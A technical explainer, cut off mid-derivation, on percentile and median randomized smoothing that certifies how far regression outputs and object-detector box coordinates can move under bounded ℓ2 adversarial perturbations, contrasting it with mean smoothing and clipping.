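# Percentile and median smoothing for certifying regression outputs and object detection boxes

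## Background: guaranteeing a numerical prediction when the input can be altered

Percentile smoothing is a method for proving how much a model's numerical output can change when someone slightly alters its input. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and reports a percentile of the results, usually the median. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to protect object detectors, which draw boxes around the cars and people in a photograph. The method applies to any regression model, meaning any model that outputs a number or a set of numbers, and is not limited to photographs.

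### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an adversary adds to an input x to make the model's output wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known example, in which a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint to see.

Random noise of the same size would rarely do this. For example, a model might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Changing every input by 0.01 with random signs shifts the sum by about 0.01, because most of the contributions cancel. Choosing each sign to match its weight shifts the sum by 1, a hundred times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this accumulation of small effects across many coordinates as the cleanest explanation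 of adversarial examples. The simplest attacks find the direction that increases the model's error for each coordinate and push every coordinate that way.

Any guarantee needs a limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual measure of size for smoothing is the Euclidean, or ℓ2, length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which must be at most ε. An adversary can then reach any input in a ball of radius ε around x. A change of 0.3 to one pixel and 0.4 to another has length 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

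Undefended object detectors fail well within limits of this kind. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attacked SSD, a common test subject in robustness research, with ε = 3. Spread evenly over the 270,000 numbers in a 300 × 300 colour image, this change is about 1.5 grey levels per number. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects in the right places, fell from 78.7 to 2.6 when the attack targeted box positions, and to 1.8 when it targeted labels.

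### An interval instead of a label

For a classifier, the natural guarantee is that the label stays the same for every perturbation in the ball. Accordingly, the standard definition of an adversarial example is an input x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). This definition is nearly useless for a regression model because it counts any change in the output, even a box edge moving from pixel 341.2 to pixel 341.3, and almost any change to the image will move the edge that much.

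A certificate for a regression model limits how far the output can move by giving an interval that provably contains the output under any input perturbation of length at most ε. For the left edge of a pedestrian's box, the interval might run from pixel 335 to pixel 349. Some researchers, such as Zhang and Frank (2026) in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, instead fix how far the output may move and look for the largest perturbation radius at which the guarantee still holds.

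Regression certificates are harder to judge than label certificates. A label certificate either holds or fails at a given ε, whereas a certified interval can hold and still be too wide to be useful, and the acceptable width depends on the application.

### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Researchers addressed classification first. Many early defences were heuristics, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Methods with proofs often traced the possible values through the network layer by layer, which was feasible only for fairly small networks or particular designs.

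Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It starts with a base model f, such as a network that assigns a label to a photograph. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. With σ = 0.25, a typical pixel moves by about 64 grey levels, so the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. The smoothed model returns the label that f gives most often under this noise.

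The guarantee uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, goes back from a probability to a value: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Suppose that f returns its most frequent label with probability p_A under the noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every perturbation shorter than

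R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. A proof shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. Earlier papers had given guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii.

On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best classifier from Cohen and colleagues was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of the test images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, raised that to 56% by training the base model on attacked images. Certifying larger radii greatly reduces accuracy. At radius 3, the figure for Cohen and colleagues was 12%, and the noise required (σ = 1) lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%, compared with 67% at σ = 0.25.

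Certification also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so it is estimated from samples, and the certificate holds with some confidence level c over the random draw of the noise. Cohen and colleagues set c at 99.9% and used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

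### How far a probability can move

The radius for classifiers follows from a more general fact about yes-or-no events, and percentile certificates rest on the same fact. Take any yes-or-no question about the base model's output, such as "is the label *cat*?" or "does the left edge of the box lie at or below pixel 120?" Suppose that the answer is yes with probability q when the noise is centred at x. The adversary then moves the centre to x + δ, with ‖δ‖₂ at most ε. The new probability q′ must satisfy

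Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) ≤ q′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ).

For q = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 1.28. Subtracting and adding 0.5 gives 0.78 and 1.78, and applying Φ to those gives 0.783 and 0.963. So if an event has probability 0.9 before the adversary alters the input, its probability stays between about 0.783 and 0.963 after any alteration within the limit. If ε/σ doubles to 1, the lower bound drops to 0.61.

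The noisy inputs can be pictured as a round cloud of points centred at x. The inputs for which the answer is yes form a region, probably a very complicated one, that contains a share q of the cloud. The formula comes from finding which region with initial share q would lose the most when the adversary shifts the cloud by δ.

Shifting the Gaussian cloud by δ lowers its density behind and raises it ahead. The ratio of the new density to the old at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on z, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. Among regions that hold a given share of the original cloud, the one that holds the smallest share after the shift is therefore the half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same original share would replace some points behind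 the boundary with points beyond it, where the ratio is higher. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, applied to two Gaussians.

Along the line of δ, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a half-space with share q of the cloud behind its boundary has that boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(q) ahead of x. (The distance is negative when q is below one half, which puts the boundary behind x.) Moving the centre forward by ε reduces this distance to σΦ⁻¹(q) − ε. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from the opposite half-space, which the cloud moves into.

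Salman and colleagues proved the same result differently, by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the probability, as a function of the input, can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Either proof gives the classifier's radius R, which is the distance at which the lower bound on the top label's probability meets the upper bound on the runner-up's.

The formula contains neither the number of coordinates d nor anything about the internal structure of f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same closed form and stresses that it holds regardless of the model's architecture. The bound is pessimistic because it must cover a base model whose yes-region is a half-space oriented in the worst possible direction. For most real networks, the probability will probably change less than the bound allows.

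Percentiles let this bound apply to numerical outputs. A share p of the outputs lie at or below the p-th percentile, and the median is the percentile with p = 0.5. If 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph give 1,000 positions for the left edge of a box, and the 900th smallest is pixel 120, then 120 is the 90th percentile of that sample. This amounts to giving the event "the edge lies at or below 120" a probability of 0.9, and the bound limits how far that probability can move when the input is altered. The percentile theorem turns this limit into an interval for the median, whereas the matching bound for an average works only if the outputs have a known range.

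### Stability and correctness

The certificate covers only the smoothed model. The base model is as fragile as before, so anyone who certifies a smoothed detector and then deploys the base detector to save time has no guarantee. Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on the smoothed prediction because that is the number a user receives.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is accurate. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label. Every input earns a certificate, but the accuracy is poor. Similarly, a regression model that predicts an age of 37 for every face has a certified interval of zero width. Certified accuracy, the usual measure for classifiers, therefore counts a prediction only if it is both certified and correct.

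Cullen and colleagues also point out that someone may have attacked the input before it reached the model. The certificate then describes the surroundings of the altered input, and it is no evidence that the input is clean. They conclude that certificates may give users a false sense of security. This is a fair warning about how people read the word "guarantee", but the interval is still useful. If the attacker's change had length at most ε, the original input lies within ε of the one received, so the smoothed model's output on the original also lies inside the interval. A user who trusts the smoothed model on clean inputs therefore knows how far the attack could have moved the output.

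These guarantees do not cover changes outside the ℓ2 ball. Stickers on a stop sign or a slight rotation of the whole picture can easily change the input by more than any ℓ2 distance that smoothing can certify, so they need separate guarantees.

### What an object detector outputs

Chiang and colleagues designed percentile smoothing for object detectors, whose output is awkward to certify. A detector takes an image and returns a list whose length depends on the image. Each entry has a class label, such as "car", and a box described by four numbers (the horizontal and vertical positions of two opposite corners). The detector also computes an objectness score for each entry, which is its confidence that the box contains an object.

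The network proposes far more boxes than there are objects, often several for the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It first discards every box whose objectness score falls below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until each one has been kept or deleted.

The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

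IoU(b₁, b₂) = area(b₁ ∩ b₂) / area(b₁ ∪ b₂).

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two 10 × 10 boxes are offset horizontally by 2 units, they share 80 units of area out of a combined 120, so their IoU is 0.67. If they are also offset vertically by 2 units, the IoU drops to 64/136, or 0.47. Under a common rule, a detection is correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so a box of the right size that is off by a fifth of its width and a fifth of its height counts as a miss.

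An attacker can target any part of a detector's output. Lébé and colleagues tested attacks that remove correct boxes, add false ones or change labels. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to increase the sum of the detector's labelling and positioning errors, so a single perturbation may damage either.

The filtering steps also make it hard to prove anything by analysing the detector's internals. If a score drops from just above the threshold to just below it, a whole box is removed, and a change in which box scores highest can change which of its neighbours are kept. Lébé and colleagues, who build detectors with limited sensitivity to their inputs, name non-maximum suppression, IoU matching and the regression of box positions as the reasons such limits do not readily yield certificates for detection. Smoothing does not require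 analysing any of these steps. It can treat everything from the pixels to the final list as the base model f, provided that the list is first turned into a fixed set of numbers.

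## Averaging noisy predictions, and why it needs bounded or clipped outputs

The simplest way to combine many noisy predictions into one is to average them. Mean smoothing replaces the base model f with

g(x) = E[f(x + G)],

where G is the Gaussian noise and E denotes the average over all draws of it. Classifier certificates already rest on averages of this kind. The probability of the label "cat" is the average of a function that equals 1 when the base model returns "cat" and 0 when it does not. The same reasoning extends to numerical outputs if they have a known smallest and largest value.

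### The certificate for an average

Suppose that the outputs of f always lie between l and u. The rescaled model (f − l)/(u − l) then lies between 0 and 1, and the bound on yes-or-no events applies to it even though it also takes values in between. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves this by adding a second source of randomness. In effect, a rescaled output of 0.7 becomes a biased coin that lands on "yes" with probability 0.7. The probability of a yes, over both the noise and the coin, equals the average rescaled output, so any limit on how far the probability can move also applies to the average.

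It follows that Φ⁻¹ of the rescaled average changes by at most ε/σ under any perturbation of length at most ε. Chiang and colleagues define η = σΦ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)) and undo the rescaling, which gives

l + (u − l)·Φ((η − ε)/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ((η + ε)/σ).

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) derive the same bound in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They also describe the base model that attains it, which outputs u on one side of a flat boundary and l on the other, so nobody can prove a narrower interval from the average, range and noise level alone.

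The interval can be very wide. For example, for the left edge of a box in an image 640 pixels wide, l = 0 and u = 640. With the settings from Chiang and colleagues' detection experiments, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the ratio ε/σ is 1.44. If the noisy predictions average 320, the rescaled average is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. The limits are then Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and Φ(1.44) = 0.925, or pixels 48 and 592, so the certificate rules out only a 48-pixel strip at each side of the image. If the predictions average 32, the rescaled average is 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, and the interval runs from about pixel 1 to pixel 268.

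More noise would narrow the interval. At σ = 1, the edge with an average of 320 would have a certified range of 230 to 410, but the detector would have to find objects in images with four times as much noise.

These figures ignore sampling error. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying agents that learn from rewards, accounts for it with Hoeffding's inequality. With n noisy copies and confidence level c, the true average is at most (u − l)·√(ln(1/(1 − c))/(2n)) below the sample average, and the same margin applies above it. For the box edge, 2,000 copies and c = 99.9% give a margin of about 27 pixels on each side of the sample average, which widens the interval from 48–592 to roughly 39–601. A larger output range therefore increases both the adversary's possible effect and the margin for sampling error.

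### Why an infinite range leaves nothing to certify

Suppose a model's noisy outputs average 10 and have no known bound. The model might output 10 for every noisy copy, or it might output 10,000 in a half-space that contains 0.1% of the copies and 0 everywhere else. In the second case, with ε/σ = 1.44, a perturbation towards the half-space raises its share of the copies to about 4.9% and the average to about 495. If the half-space instead contains one copy in a million and the output there is 10 million, the same perturbation raises the average from 10 to about 4,600. Making the large output rarer and larger, while keeping the original average at 10, increases the perturbed average without limit.

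Limiting the outputs at only one end does not help. Demand for a product cannot be negative, but the examples above contain no negative outputs, so they still apply and the upper bound is still infinite. The lower bound is no better than zero, which was already known. When the adversary shifts the input away from the region with outputs of 10,000, the average falls from 10 to about 0.03.

A sample of 2,000 noisy copies has a 99.8% chance of missing a region that contains one copy in a million. If it does, the sample average will be 0, even though the true average is 10.

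Zhang and Frank point out that when outputs are unbounded, the value of the average carries no information about its stability. Adding a constant to every output shifts the average by the same amount before and after an attack, so a model that averages 10 can be as stable as one that averages 10,000. Zhang and Frank instead assess stability using the variance of the noisy outputs and the gradient of the smoothed model.

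The certificate can fail even when extreme outputs are rare. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a model whose noisy outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. More than 99% of the outputs lie between −3 and 3, but the distribution is unbounded, so the certified interval for the average is the whole number line. Real models have the same problem. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) certify detectors that score how abnormal each stretch of a data stream looks. They chose percentiles over averages because these scores typically have no upper limit and can vary a lot under noise.

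### Location, outliers and blurring

Chiang and colleagues name three weaknesses of averaging that remain even when the range is finite. One, already seen in the box-edge example, is that the width of the interval depends on where the average lies. For a rescaled average m, Salman and colleagues show that the steepest possible slope is exp(−Φ⁻¹(m)²/2)/(σ√(2π)), which is largest at m = 0.5 and falls to zero as m approaches 0 or 1. In the example, the edge can move by up to about 1,020 pixels per unit of perturbation at pixel 320, but only about 260 at pixel 32. This difference does not depend on how reliably the detector finds either edge. Chiang and colleagues warn that it leaves a system more open to attacks on the middle of the output range. In images from a forward-facing camera, the vehicle ahead usually appears in the middle.

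Averaging also ignores the shape of the output distribution, which causes two problems. First, a few outliers can distort the prediction. If the model puts an edge at pixel 100 on 98% of the noisy copies and jumps to a different object at pixel 600 on the other 2%, the average is 110, where neither object has an edge. Second, the certificate is no tighter when the predictions agree. If the model puts the edge at pixel 320 on every noisy copy, the interval still runs from 48 to 592, because the formula uses only the average. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a classifier whose confidence is 0.55 on every noisy copy. The formula must also cover a classifier that is fully confident on 55% of the copies and has zero confidence on the rest, so it guarantees an average above one half only up to a perturbation of 0.13σ.

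They fix this by using the whole distribution. They divide the output range at a series of thresholds, bound the probability of exceeding each threshold with the formula for yes-or-no events, and combine these bounds into a bound on the average. In their experiments on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, this method certified clearly larger radii than using the average alone.

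The end points of the range still matter. Suppose all 2,000 noisy copies put the box edge between pixels 310 and 330. At 99.9% confidence, up to 4.4% of all possible copies could still put it above 330. A perturbation with ε/σ = 1.44 could raise that share to 39%, and the certificate must cover the case where all of those copies put the edge at pixel 640. The upper limit is then 330 + 0.39 × 310, or about 452, and the lower limit is about 188. With 100,000 copies the interval shrinks to about 265–375, which is much narrower than 48–592 but requires 50 times as many runs of the detector. If u were infinite, the upper limit would again be infinite, because sampling cannot rule out a small share of copies above 330.

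The remaining weakness, blurring, affects the prediction even without an attack. An average of discrete values is usually not one of those values. If a detector codes "car" as 3 and "bus" as 6, a mixture of the two can average 4.5, which is not a label. Similarly, an average of two separate boxes may surround the empty space between them. Wu and colleagues note a similar problem with game scores, where the average may be a number of won rounds that no game can produce. Averaging can also distort continuous outputs. In a one-dimensional illustration from Chiang and colleagues, it pulled the outputs towards a central value, making them too high at one point and too low at another, while the median stayed closer to the original function.

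### Clipping the outputs

A model without a known range can be given one. Clipping replaces f(x) with

min(u, max(l, f(x))),

which leaves values between l and u alone and moves all others to the nearer end. The clipped function is a new base model, and its outputs lie in [l, u] by construction. The certificate therefore holds for the smoothed version of the clipped model, whatever limits the user chose and however badly they fit the original outputs.

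The limits l and u must be the same for every input. If the user recomputed them from the noisy copies of each new input, the adversary's change would move the limits too, and the theorem would not apply, because it compares two averages of one fixed function.

Wu and colleagues needed clipping because their agents choose actions with a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the range of those estimates is not known in advance. They estimated a range from the network's outputs over sampled runs of the game and clipped the outputs to it. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, similarly take limits for pedestrians' future positions from a model's predictions on its training data. A poor estimate of the range makes the predictions worse but does not invalidate the proof.

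A narrower range gives a narrower certified interval but can make the prediction less accurate. With ε/σ = 1.44 and an average halfway between l and u, the interval always covers 85% of the range. Clipping the box edge to pixels 256–384 therefore narrows the interval for an average of 320 from 48–592 to 266–374. Most of this improvement comes from the clipping itself, which already keeps the output within 256–384, and the proof removes only ten more pixels from each end.

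Clipping to a narrow range also produces wrong answers. If a box has its edge at pixel 500 and the detector finds it in every noisy copy, the clipped output is 384 each time. The rescaled average is then exactly 1, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, and the certified interval has zero width even though the prediction is 116 pixels off. Edges near a limit have a smaller error of the same kind. If the noisy positions scatter around 384 with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, clipping moves every position above 384 down to 384, and the average drops to about 376.

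A wide range avoids these errors but weakens the guarantee. For example, the certificate that Wu and colleagues use for single actions gives the perturbation radius within which the best action stays the best. Suppose all outputs lie between 3 and 7, and the top two actions average 6 and 4. The radius is 0.67σ if the user sets the range to 3–7, 0.25σ for 0–10, and only 0.10σ for 0–100, even though the network and its outputs are identical.

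Wu and colleagues took the limits on an agent's total reward per game from the environment's specification, and these limits can be much wider than the range of rewards the agent actually collects. On the Atari games Freeway and Pong, their lower bound on the average reward was much looser than their lower bound on the median reward. Part of that gap arises because they used a simpler, linear bound for the average, whose constant is twice the steepest slope permitted by the sharper lemma from Salman and colleagues. Using the sharper lemma would narrow the gap, but the wide range would still loosen the bound on the average.

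### Where averaging is adequate

These problems are minor when outputs have a narrow natural range. The confidence scores that Kumar and colleagues certify lie between 0 and 1. Averaging them keeps information that a vote discards, since a vote counts a noisy copy with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. If the average score is 0.95 and ε is half of σ, the average stays above 0.87 under every allowed perturbation. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same lemma to a robustness score between 0 and 1 for networks that turn inputs into internal representations.

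A natural range can still be too wide to give a useful certificate. In one experiment, Zhang and Frank estimate ages from photographs of faces, with outputs limited to 0–116 years. For an average prediction of 40, the certificate based on the average and the range alone gives an interval of about 30 to 51 years, even when ε is only a quarter of σ. An interval this wide might be enough to tell adults from small children, but not to check whether a customer is over 18 when the prediction is close to that age.

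Averaging also works well when the average is very close to an end of the range. If a model scores the risk of a fault from 0 to 1 and its noisy scores average 0.001, then even at ε/σ = 1.44 the average cannot rise above 0.05. That bound is useful to an operator who raises an alarm at 0.5, but not to one who raises it at 0.01, because it still allows the score to grow fiftyfold.

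## Percentile and median smoothing: the guarantee, its proof and its computation

Percentile smoothing reports the value at a chosen rank. If 2,000 noisy copies of a photograph give 2,000 positions for the left edge of a box, the median is the position in the middle of the sorted list. It stays the same even if the largest position changes from pixel 600 to pixel 6 million. The mean would change, so the certificate for mean smoothing needs a known output range. Chiang and colleagues proved a certificate for percentiles that does not need one.

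### Two definitions of a percentile

There are two ways to define the p-th percentile of the noisy outputs exactly, and Chiang and colleagues use both:

sup form: h_p(x) = sup{y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≤ p}

inf form: h_p(x) = inf{y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≥ p}

The inf form is the smallest value with at least a share p of the outputs at or below it. The sup form is the upper end of the set of values with at most a share p of the outputs at or below them.

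The two forms differ only when the outputs have a gap and exactly a share p of them lies below it. Discrete outputs can easily have such gaps. Suppose a detector codes "car" as 3 and "bus" as 6, and returns each label on exactly half of the noisy copies. The share of outputs at or below y is then 0 for y below 3, 0.5 from 3 up to 6, and 1 from 6 upwards. The inf form of the median is 3 and the sup form is 6, both of which are real labels. If the detector instead returns "car" on 60% of the copies, both forms give 3.

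The definition also needs "sup" rather than "max". An early draft of the paper by Chiang and colleagues used "max", and a reviewer showed that this fails for a model that outputs 0 for every input. The values with at most half of the outputs at or below them are then all the negative numbers, which have no maximum. Their supremum is 0, which is the right answer.

### The percentile theorem

Fix a percentile p, a noise level σ and a perturbation limit ε, and define two new levels, one below p and one above it:

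p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

The theorem states that, for every perturbation δ of length at most ε,

h_{p₋}(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_{p₊}(x).

The middle quantity is the smoothed prediction after an attack. The two limits are percentiles of the noisy outputs at the given input x, so computing them doesn't require searching for attacks. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and the levels are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). At ε/σ = 1.44 these are 0.075 and 0.925, so the attacked median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the noisy outputs at x.

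In this form, the theorem requires the same definition of a percentile throughout, either inf or sup. The proof below uses inf. Chiang and colleagues instead use sup for the lower limit and inf for the upper limit. Their interval is slightly narrower when a level coincides exactly with a gap, which hardly ever happens in practice, and their guarantee holds for perturbations strictly shorter than ε.

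### The proof

The proof starts with the upper limit. Let u = h_{p₊}(x) be the upper percentile at the original input, and consider the event that the base model's output is at or below u.

By the definition of a percentile, this event has probability at least p₊ when the noise is centred at x. The adversary then moves the centre to x + δ. The bound on yes-or-no events limits how far the probability can fall, and it leaves at least

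Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ε/σ).

By the choice of p₊, Φ⁻¹(p₊) equals Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ, so the ε/σ terms cancel, leaving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p. Therefore at least a share p of the outputs at x + δ lies at or below u. The p-th percentile at x + δ is the smallest value with this property, so it is at most u.

For the lower limit, let ℓ = h_{p₋}(x) and take any y < ℓ. At x, the share of outputs at or below y is less than p₋, because ℓ is the smallest value at which this share reaches p₋. The adversary can raise the share at y only to a value below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + ε/σ) = p, so no value below ℓ can be the p-th percentile at x + δ.

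The thresholds u and ℓ depend on x, but the proof still holds when an attack δ changes the input, because both thresholds stay fixed while δ varies. Once u has a value, such as pixel 327, the inputs for which the model's output is at or below 327 form a fixed region, and the bound covers every shift of the noise distribution relative to that region.

Chiang and colleagues make the same argument using averages. They apply the lemma from Salman and colleagues to a function that outputs 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Percentile smoothing thus uses the same mathematics as mean smoothing, but applies it to whether an output passes a threshold, which has a known range because it is always recorded as 0 or 1.

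### The box edge at pixel 320

In the earlier example, a detector's noisy predictions for the left edge of a box averaged 320 in an image 640 pixels wide. With ε/σ = 1.44, mean smoothing certified only that the average stays between pixels 48 and 592.

Suppose the noisy predictions are roughly normal, with a mean of 320 pixels and a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Their 92.5th percentile is 1.44 standard deviations, or 7.2 pixels, above the mean, and their 7.5th percentile is the same distance below it. The certified interval for the median is therefore 320 ± 7.2 pixels, or about 313 to 327. In general, if the outputs are normal with standard deviation s, the median can move by at most s·ε/σ.

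| ε/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile | Certified interval for the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 320 ± 2.5 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 320 ± 5 |
| 1.44 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 320 ± 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 320 ± 10 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 99.87 | 320 ± 15 |

The interval now depends on how closely the noisy predictions agree. If their standard deviation were 1 pixel, the interval would be 320 ± 1.4, and if the detector gave the same position every time, its width would be zero. The margin doesn't depend on where the edge is in the image, so an edge at pixel 32 with the same spread also has a margin of 7.2 pixels.

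Percentiles other than the median work the same way, but their intervals are lopsided. A shop that wants a cautious demand forecast might report the 90th percentile of the noisy forecasts. At ε/σ = 0.5, the limits are the 78.3rd and 96.3rd percentiles. For normal outputs, both limits are equally far in value from the 90th percentile, but demand often has a long upper tail, which puts the upper limit much further away than the lower one.

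More noise can narrow or widen the interval, because it lowers ε/σ but also spreads out the predictions. If σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, ε/σ falls from 1.44 to 0.72. The margin then shrinks to 5.8 pixels if the predictions' standard deviation rises from 5 to 8 pixels, but grows to 8.6 if it rises to 12. For a model that is linear in its input, the spread grows in proportion to σ, so the interval is the same at every noise level.

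### Why no narrower interval is possible

For a linear model, the certificate is exact. Suppose the edge position is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and noise with σ = 0.25 gives it a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The weights then have a Euclidean length of 5/0.25 = 20, so a perturbation of length 0.36 aligned with the weights moves the edge by 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 pixels, which is the full certified margin. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that when a base classifier is linear, their certified radius is the true distance to the decision boundary.

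A similar construction works for any distribution of outputs. Let Q(q) be the q-th percentile of the noisy outputs at x, let v be a direction of length 1, and define a base model

f(z) = Q(Φ(vᵀ(z − x)/σ)).

When the noise is centred at x, vᵀ(z − x)/σ has a standard normal distribution. Φ therefore maps it to a uniform variable on [0, 1], which Q maps to an output with the required distribution. An adversary who shifts the input by ε in the direction v raises the median of vᵀ(z − x)/σ from 0 to ε/σ. The median output then becomes Q(Φ(ε/σ)), which equals the upper limit in the theorem.

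The noise level and the distribution of outputs at x are therefore not enough to prove a narrower interval. That would require more information about the base model, such as how its outputs vary with direction.

### No output range, and little use for clipping

Outputs above the 92.5th percentile or below the 7.5th can be arbitrarily extreme, even infinite, without affecting the interval. For example, the model from the previous section outputs 10 million for one noisy copy in a million and 0 for the rest. An attack with ε/σ = 1.44 raises the share of huge outputs to about 0.05%. This multiplies the average several hundredfold, but the median stays at 0 because the share is still far below half.

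Clipping barely helps with percentiles, although it was essential for averages with no known range, because percentiles commute with nondecreasing functions such as clipping. If φ is continuous and never decreases, applying φ to every noisy output and then taking the p-th percentile gives the same result as taking the percentile first and then applying φ. This holds because φ never reverses the order of two outputs, so the output at the p-th percentile keeps its position.

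Clipping is a function of this kind, so the certified interval for the clipped model is the original interval clipped to [l, u]. The interval for the box edge is 313–327 whether the limits are 0–640 or 256–384, but with averages the same change of limits made the interval much narrower. If the upper bound on the median is infinite, clipping replaces it with u, but this adds no information because a clipped output can never exceed u.

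Limits that are too narrow still produce wrong answers, just as they do for averages, and with percentiles there is no reason to take this risk.

The same property lets a user change units freely. A forecaster can certify the logarithm of demand, convert both limits back, and get the same limits as certifying demand directly. This fails for averages, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. A decreasing function, such as the conversion from speed to travel time, reverses the order of the outputs, so the p-th percentile becomes the (1 − p)-th.

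### When the interval is still useless

A percentile certificate is narrow only if the outputs between the two limiting percentiles lie close together, so two separated clusters of outputs can make it wide. Suppose the detector puts the edge near pixel 100 on 90% of the noisy copies and near pixel 600 on the other 10%, because it sometimes finds a different object. At ε/σ = 1.44, the upper limit is the 92.5th percentile, which falls in the cluster near 600. The certified interval therefore runs from about 100 to about 600, even though the median is near 100 and most users would call the prediction stable.

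The interval is this wide because, in the worst case, the attack raises the share of copies near 600 from 10% to 56%, which moves the median to 600. If the smaller cluster held only 2% of the copies, the attack could raise its share to at most 27%, the median would remain near 100, and the interval would cover only the main cluster. The attack can move the median to the smaller cluster only if that cluster starts with more than 7.5% of the copies. When the clusters are nearly equal in size, even a tiny perturbation may move the median from one to the other. With a split of 51% to 49% and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.006 could be enough.

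The median always stays close to one of the two clusters, so it can only switch between them abruptly, while an average would move gradually as their shares change.

Missing outputs cause a similar failure. A detector sometimes finds no box, and Chiang and colleagues set the missing value to ∞. If more than 7.5% of the outputs are infinite at ε/σ = 1.44, the 92.5th percentile is infinite and the certificate has no upper limit, though the lower limit may still be useful.

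Missing outputs widen the interval even when there are too few to remove its upper limit. If 7% are missing, the 92.5th percentile of all outputs is the 99.5th percentile of those that exist. For predictions with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the upper limit is then about 12.8 pixels above 320, compared with 7.2 when nothing is missing. At ε/σ = 2, a missing share of 2.3% would remove the limit.

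### Estimating the limits from noisy copies

Nobody can calculate the exact percentiles of a neural network's noisy outputs, so the user has to estimate them from n noisy copies. The user runs the base model on each copy and sorts the results:

K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ K_n.

The k-th smallest value, K_k, is called the k-th order statistic. The user should choose an order statistic that is at least as large as the true percentile with confidence c. With 2,000 copies, this means going further up the sorted list than K₁₈₅₀, the simple estimate of the 92.5th percentile. That estimate is too low about half of the time, and the certificate would then be wrong.

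How far up depends only on counting. Let t be the true p₊ percentile, which is unknown. K_k is too low exactly when K_k < t, which means that at least k of the n outputs lie below t. Each output lies below t with probability at most p₊, independently of the others. The number of outputs below t therefore behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p₊, or one that lands heads less often. K_k is high enough whenever this number is k − 1 or less, so

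P(K_k ≥ t) ≥ Σ C(n, i) p₊ⁱ (1 − p₊)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The user picks the smallest k for which the sum is at least c.

The lower limit mirrors this. K_j is at or below the true p₋ percentile whenever at least j outputs are, which has probability at least

Σ C(n, i) p₋ⁱ (1 − p₋)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = j to i = n,
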